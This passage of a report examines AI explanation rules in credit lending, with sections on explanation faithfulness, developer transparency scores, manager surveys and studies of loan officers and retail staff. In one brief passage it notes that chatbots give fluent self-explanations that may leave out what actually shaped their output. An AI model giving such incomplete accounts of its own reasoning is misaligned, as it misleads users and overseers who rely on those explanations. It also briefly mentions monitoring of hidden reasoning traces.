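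US law is formally stricter, because it requires the stated reasons to be the real ones. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when the real one was, for example, the applicant's race. The applicant could not detect this from the notice. Often the bank could not either, if it bought both the model and the explanation tool and relied on the supplier's assurances about them.

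*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial data and standard public datasets and found that none was best in all conditions. An honest bank that picks a method because it is well known may therefore send plausible but wrong reasons. LIME, for example, is widely known but did badly in the Stanford tests.

An accurate explanation can also leave out what the applicant needs to know. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because her file contains an €8,000 debt that isn't hers. The bank tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €400 a month higher. She thinks her income is the problem and has no reason to check her file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that such explanations are cheap to produce but poor at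 revealing errors in data or computation, which makes them a weak basis for challenging a decision.

Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that the right to an explanation is misleading because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different for one to explain the other. Górski would keep the right but read it more broadly, requiring the bank to justify the refusal as well as describe the model. For instance, the bank might have to show that the repayments would have left the applicant too little to live on. This would help her more than a list of weights, but each letter would cost more because it would need staff who understand both her finances and the law.

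These works show how an explanation can fail, but they do not measure how often lenders' letters do. That would require comparing a large sample of them with the models behind the decisions. It is also unclear whether explanation rules make matters worse. Standard phrases such as "length of residence" are older than machine learning, and without the rules most refused applicants would probably get no reason. The rules do harm if a reassuring letter discourages an applicant from challenging a decision she would otherwise have questioned.

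### What developers disclose voluntarily

Firms also hold back information that no rule requires them to publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its 100 indicators include whether developers disclose their training data, computing and energy use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rose and then fell sharply.

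| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Neither change is as large as it looks. The 2023 index used only information that was already public. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many of the indicators and made several others harder to meet. It also added new companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each.

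But part of the decline is real. The scores of six developers fell by an average of 15.5 points between 2024 and 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon lost only 2. The stricter indicators cannot easily explain such different results, because they applied to all six. Some developers also withdrew information they had given before. AI21 Labs published the computing and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three highest scorers.

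Who a company sells to seems to affect its score. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which may need documentation before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that did not, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

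A developer's decision to hide its model's reasoning affects a refused borrower more directly than the index does, since the index doesn't measure whether she gets a reason. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning trace and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals can use full traces to train their own models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it greatly improved smaller models' mathematics by training them on hundreds of thousands of examples from its own R1 model. Google and Anthropic started showing summaries of long traces in May 2025.

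OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It wanted to monitor traces that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. No explanation rule caused the change, so it is evidence that competition can make developers less transparent even when no rule prompts it.

Hiding the trace also moves costs to the deployer. The bank still pays for reasoning it cannot read, and if the summary omits what caused a refusal, the bank has to pay for extra runs of the model to find out.

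### Fifty years of credit scoring

American credit scoring is the longest test of an explanation rule. Lenders have used scoring models more and more since the duty to give reasons began in 1976, so the duty did not stop them from automating their decisions. FinRegLab attributes the models' spread to their speed, consistency and predictive power.

The duty to explain refusals may even have helped credit scoring spread. It also applies when a loan officer makes the decision, and a points table makes reasons easier to produce. If an applicant lost 40 points for late payments and 25 for a short credit history, software can instantly put both reasons in a letter, while a loan officer has to write down why she said no. But this worked because early scorecards were simple. The growth of scoring is therefore good evidence that explanation rules are compatible with automation, but weaker evidence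 that they leave lenders free to use black-box models.

Adoption has grown under European-style rules too. The UK kept the GDPR's rights on automated decisions after it left the EU, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found the share of financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. Foundation models, which are among the hardest to explain, made up 17% of uses. Many of these uses involve no decision about a person, so the figures are weak evidence about credit models.

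Explanation rules have also created a market for explanation tools. Seven technology companies, including Zest AI, Stratyfy, H2O.ai and Fiddler Labs, joined FinRegLab's research on tools for managing machine-learning credit models, which examined, among other things, whether the tools could help lenders write adverse action notices. Lenders also buy such tools to find faults in their models and check for discrimination, so the companies might exist without the duty to give reasons, but that duty gives every American lender with a complex model a reason to buy them. FinRegLab's market survey found that both banks and other lenders were already using machine learning to decide on loans, and that many more firms were looking closely at it.

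## Whether explanations make people and firms adopt AI

Many people in business believe that explanations pay for themselves, because understanding a system leads people to trust it and then use it. In *Explainable AI*, the business students Quinto and Purohit call explainability "a key ingredient of establishing trust". Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust. If this belief is right, a bank that pays for explanations recovers the cost through wider use of its system, so who pays first matters much less.

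How widely a credit model is used depends on whether the bank buys it, whether loan officers follow its recommendations, and whether customers put up with the results. An explanation can help with one of these decisions and hinder another.

### What managers planned after reading about regulation

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested how American managers react to the prospect of AI regulation. They collected 2,610 responses through an online survey company in August 2019 and kept 1,245, all from managers in healthcare, retail and transport. Most of the people they dropped were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, or admitted to not paying full attention.

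All the managers first read that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit. The control group then read that executives would need to think about several issues, including transparency and "explainability". The other four groups read about a law or a regulator instead. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4.

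| What the managers read about | Planned number of processes using AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | Down 0.55 | Up 3 points |
| The regulator of their own industry | No significant change | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Down slightly more than for the bill | Up 2.7 points |
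| California's privacy law | Down, but significant only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | No change |

The bill would have made firms disclose how they designed and trained their AI systems and report the systems' effects to a government agency. Reading about it reduced managers' planned use of AI by about 16% but did not significantly reduce their total planned spending on AI. Out of a $100,000 budget, they would spend $3,000 more on developing a strategy, mainly by cutting employee training and purchases from outside suppliers. Developers could therefore lose sales before a law takes effect.

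After reading the reminder about existing law, firms planned to use less AI, even though that law already applied to them. They were probably reacting to uncertainty about lawsuits, since the text gave them no new duty to pay for.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a duty to explain, because the control group also read about explainability. The texts about industry regulators came closest to describing such a duty. Healthcare managers, for instance, read that the Food and Drug Administration would assess how firms managed risks related to transparency and explainability. The regulator texts led managers to rate explainability as more important, but on average did not significantly reduce their planned use of AI. In retail, however, all four texts reduced planned use by 23–28%.

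*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the experiment, examines both managers' plans and their views on ethics. The team's Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, describes a trade-off in which managers who read about regulation care more about issues such as safety but plan to use less AI.

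Most of the fall came from businesses with revenue below $10 million a year. The bill would have covered only firms with annual revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so most of these small businesses would probably have been exempt. Stating clearly who is exempt would take a legislature almost no effort and might prevent some of this reaction.

Managers may react less strongly today because they already know about regulation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026) reports that 84% of 300 American business leaders expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier.

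Intentions are not behaviour, as Brookings acknowledges, and neither are the obstacles that firms name in surveys.

### What firms say is stopping them

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked firms that had considered AI but did not use it for their reasons. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the 2025 results for firms with at least ten employees:

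| Reason for not using AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Too little expertise | 70.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% |
| Worries about privacy and data protection | 52.72% |
| No use for AI in the business | 17.79% |

Only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI but were not using it, according to BCCI. The other non-users had never considered AI, so a lack of explanations can hardly have put them off.

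None of these four reasons is explicitly about explanations. But a firm that turned down a credit model because it could not explain the results might have chosen legal uncertainty or lack of expertise, so those answers could include some concern about explainability. Such a firm might also have chosen "ethical considerations", but only 3.45% of all European businesses gave that reason (Euronews, 2026).

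Surveys of financial firms are more detailed. In the 2024 UK survey, the Bank of England asked separately about regulatory and non-regulatory constraints. Data protection was the biggest regulatory constraint, followed by rules on resilience and outside suppliers. The biggest non-regulatory constraint was the safety and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skills.

CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveys the financial industry worldwide. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lack of explainability remains one of the top-ranked risks, but the problems that hinder adoption are poor data, old computer systems and a lack of skilled staff. Firms can evidently worry about opaque models and still use them. In the UK, 86% of financial firms now use AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*).

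Explainability may matter more after a firm has decided to use AI than before. In late 2025 the Bank of England (2026) held three AI roundtables with banks and insurers about what constrained them. Participants supported the regulator's existing framework. Delays came partly from within the firms, where cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods slowed deployment, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). A risk department that cannot see how a model reaches its results has good reason to take longer. Better explanations might therefore help a bank start using a model sooner, even if they had no effect on its decision to buy the model. If a credit model earns €100,000 a month and explanations shorten validation by two months, they are worth €200,000 to the bank, apart from any value they have for loan officers.

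### The retailer whose staff preferred the black box

Buying a system achieves little if employees ignore it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

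For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus information such as promotions and holidays. Employees could understand how the simple algorithm worked but not how the model did.

When the employees felt very uncertain about demand, they were more likely to accept the opaque model's recommendations. They also did their jobs better with it, although the two algorithms performed about equally well. Overruling the simple algorithm led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

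DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, some of them more than once, to find out why. They call the first reason "overconfident troubleshooting". Suppose a store sold 12, 12 and 6 handbags in the past three weeks, and the algorithm recommends sending ten, the average. An employee who can see this calculation might decide that bad weather caused the weak week and send 12. Employees couldn't second-guess the opaque model in this way because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendation. Such changes are sometimes right, but employees overestimated how well they understood demand.

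The second reason is that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. That makes the result harder to interpret, because the algorithms differed in data and reputation as well as interpretability. If colleagues had also helped to develop the simple algorithm, employees might have overruled it less often. The experiment also took place at a single company. It is good evidence that employees can resist an interpretable algorithm more than an opaque one, but it does not show how much of that resistance came from interpretability.

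Involving colleagues in testing could be a cheaper way for a bank to win acceptance than providing explanations. If ten loan officers each spend three days testing a credit model at €300 a day, the bank pays €9,000, less than a third of the €30,000 for preparing reasons in the earlier example. But the bank would still have to pay to prepare reasons for refused applicants, because the officers' endorsement doesn't provide them.

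### Following advice and following good advice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) avoided the retailer study's main weakness in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by giving people identical predictions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants saw how it calculated its predictions. People who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

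Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system gave them more explainable recommendations. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. An explanation can improve people's decisions without making them like the system. Tests of explanation tools have likewise found that people's stated trust does not predict how well they decide.

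People seem to respond more to an AI system's results than to explanations of its decisions. In one set of experiments, telling participants how the AI's predictions had turned out raised their trust and performance more than explaining the model did. In another, explanations did not reliably increase use of the AI and sometimes reduced it, while showing people the AI's earnings next to their own increased their trust. A retailer can easily get this kind of evidence because it sees its sales every week, but a lender has to wait longer for it.

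Whether greater acceptance covers the cost of explanations depends on how much each decision is worth. Suppose a bank's loan officers handle 20,000 applications a year, and following the model earns the bank an average of €5 more per application than ignoring it. Each percentage point of extra acceptance is then worth €1,000 a year, so explanations that cost €30,000 a year would have to raise acceptance by 30 percentage points to break even. If following the model earned an extra €50 per application instead of €5, three points would be enough. No study described here found an increase of 30 points, and some found no increase at all.

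Acceptance is also a poor measure of success. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 recommendations are each €100 better than what the employee would have done, and the other ten are each €1,000 worse. An employee who accepts 72 of the good recommendations and rejects all the bad ones gains the bank €7,200. An employee who accepts everything loses it €1,000. If an explanation persuaded the first employee to accept everything, the acceptance rate would rise from 72% to 100%, but the bank would be €8,200 worse off.

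### Loan officers who avoid explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers with a real $10,000 to lend. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, each participant chose between two unemployed borrowers, one labelled low-risk by an AI system and the other high-risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they had the option.

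Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid were more eager to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants without that incentive. The difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants seem to have avoided explanations that could have made them uncomfortable with the profitable choice.

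Participants had some reason to expect discomfort. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised women or people who were not white, they were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation. These explanations reduced the use of the AI, as someone worried about discrimination would want. Overruling it helped the borrower but lowered the lender's expected profit. A bank that judged its explanations by how often staff followed the model would count this as a failure.

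Chan's second experiment suggests that people undervalue explanations even when fairness is not at stake. The AI labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

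This made the explanation more useful. Participants knew the gap was harmless, so they could now discount the AI's warning if the gap had caused the label, and take it seriously if something else had. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning, in which case it rose by 23.7%.

The participants were playing a role, and professional loan officers might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a bank should not judge how useful explanations are by how many employees open them. Staff may skip an explanation because it is useless, because it might trouble their conscience, or because they don't see how it fits with what they already know. Training can address the last reason. The bank can also show the explanation automatically next to the risk score, although employees may still not read it.

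### Customers who cannot choose the model

A loan applicant does not choose the credit model, but if she is refused she can complain, apply again or go to another lender. Quinto and Purohit cite a survey of 4,400 people in which 34% said they would stop dealing with a company if an AI interaction raised ethical issues, and 36% said they would demand an explanation. Respondents were answering about an interaction that had already gone wrong, so their answers do not show that routine explanations attract customers. The earlier studies of consumers' willingness to pay found that people value explanations until the price rises.

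The form of the explanation matters too. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) examined which kinds of explanation people preferred for loan applications and online advertising. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, are popular with academics, but people generally disliked them except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. This makes sense, because an applicant who got the loan doesn't need to know how to change the decision. People also tolerated some complexity, so a bank need not reduce every refusal to a single phrase.

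People may like an explanation without acting on it. A bank could recover the cost of explaining refusals if enough refused applicants improved their finances and came back to borrow. In the earlier example, the bank spent €6,000 explaining 400 refusals. If it earns €300 on each loan, it needs 20 extra borrowers to break even, or 5% of those it refused.

That is possible but optimistic. In the Stanford tests, about 13% of refused applicants would have been accepted after improving on all four inputs that the best tools identified. If 40% of the 400 managed this and 13% of them then qualified, the bank would gain about 21 borrowers and just cover its costs. But some of those borrowers would have come back without an explanation, and others would take their improved finances to another bank, which would profit from an explanation that the first bank paid for.

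An explanation can also lead to more complaints. An applicant who learns that a debt in her file caused the refusal will object if the debt isn't hers, and the bank will have to pay someone to investigate. A vague or reassuring letter might keep her quiet at a lower cost. So customers' acceptance is no better than employees' acceptance as a measure of a good explanation, because the bank could raise it by hiding its mistakes.

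### Why people use language models without explanations

The rapid spread of language models is the most obvious evidence that people will adopt AI without explanations. Few users know how a chatbot produces its answers. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) found that 32.7% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used some form of AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. In Germany the share reached 37% in 2026, and 73% among large firms, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

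Much of this is ordinary office work. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the most common use among EU firms in 2025 was analysing written language (11.8% of firms), followed by creating images, video or audio (9.5%) and generating written or spoken language (8.8%). Someone who asks a language model to draft an email can read and correct the draft without knowing why the model chose a particular word, and a bad draft wastes a minute of her time.

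Chatbots also seem more explainable than they are. A user who asks for reasons immediately gets a fluent answer, but it may leave out what influenced the model's output. Some people may therefore adopt language models partly because they believe they are getting explanations. If so, explanations encourage adoption whether or not they are true.

Loan decisions are different because the applicant cannot check the result herself, and a mistake can do her far more harm than wasting a minute. UK financial firms are also more cautious when an AI system might act on its own. In 2024, 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). But in the 2026 survey, fewer than a tenth of firms expected to let AI agents carry out trades in the coming year, 凤凰网 reports.

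How quickly firms adopt language models is weak evidence of whether people affected by AI decisions need explanations. An office worker who finds a chatbot unreliable can stop using it, and the developer loses a customer. But a bank earns no interest from an applicant its opaque model has refused, so it loses little income by not giving her a reason.
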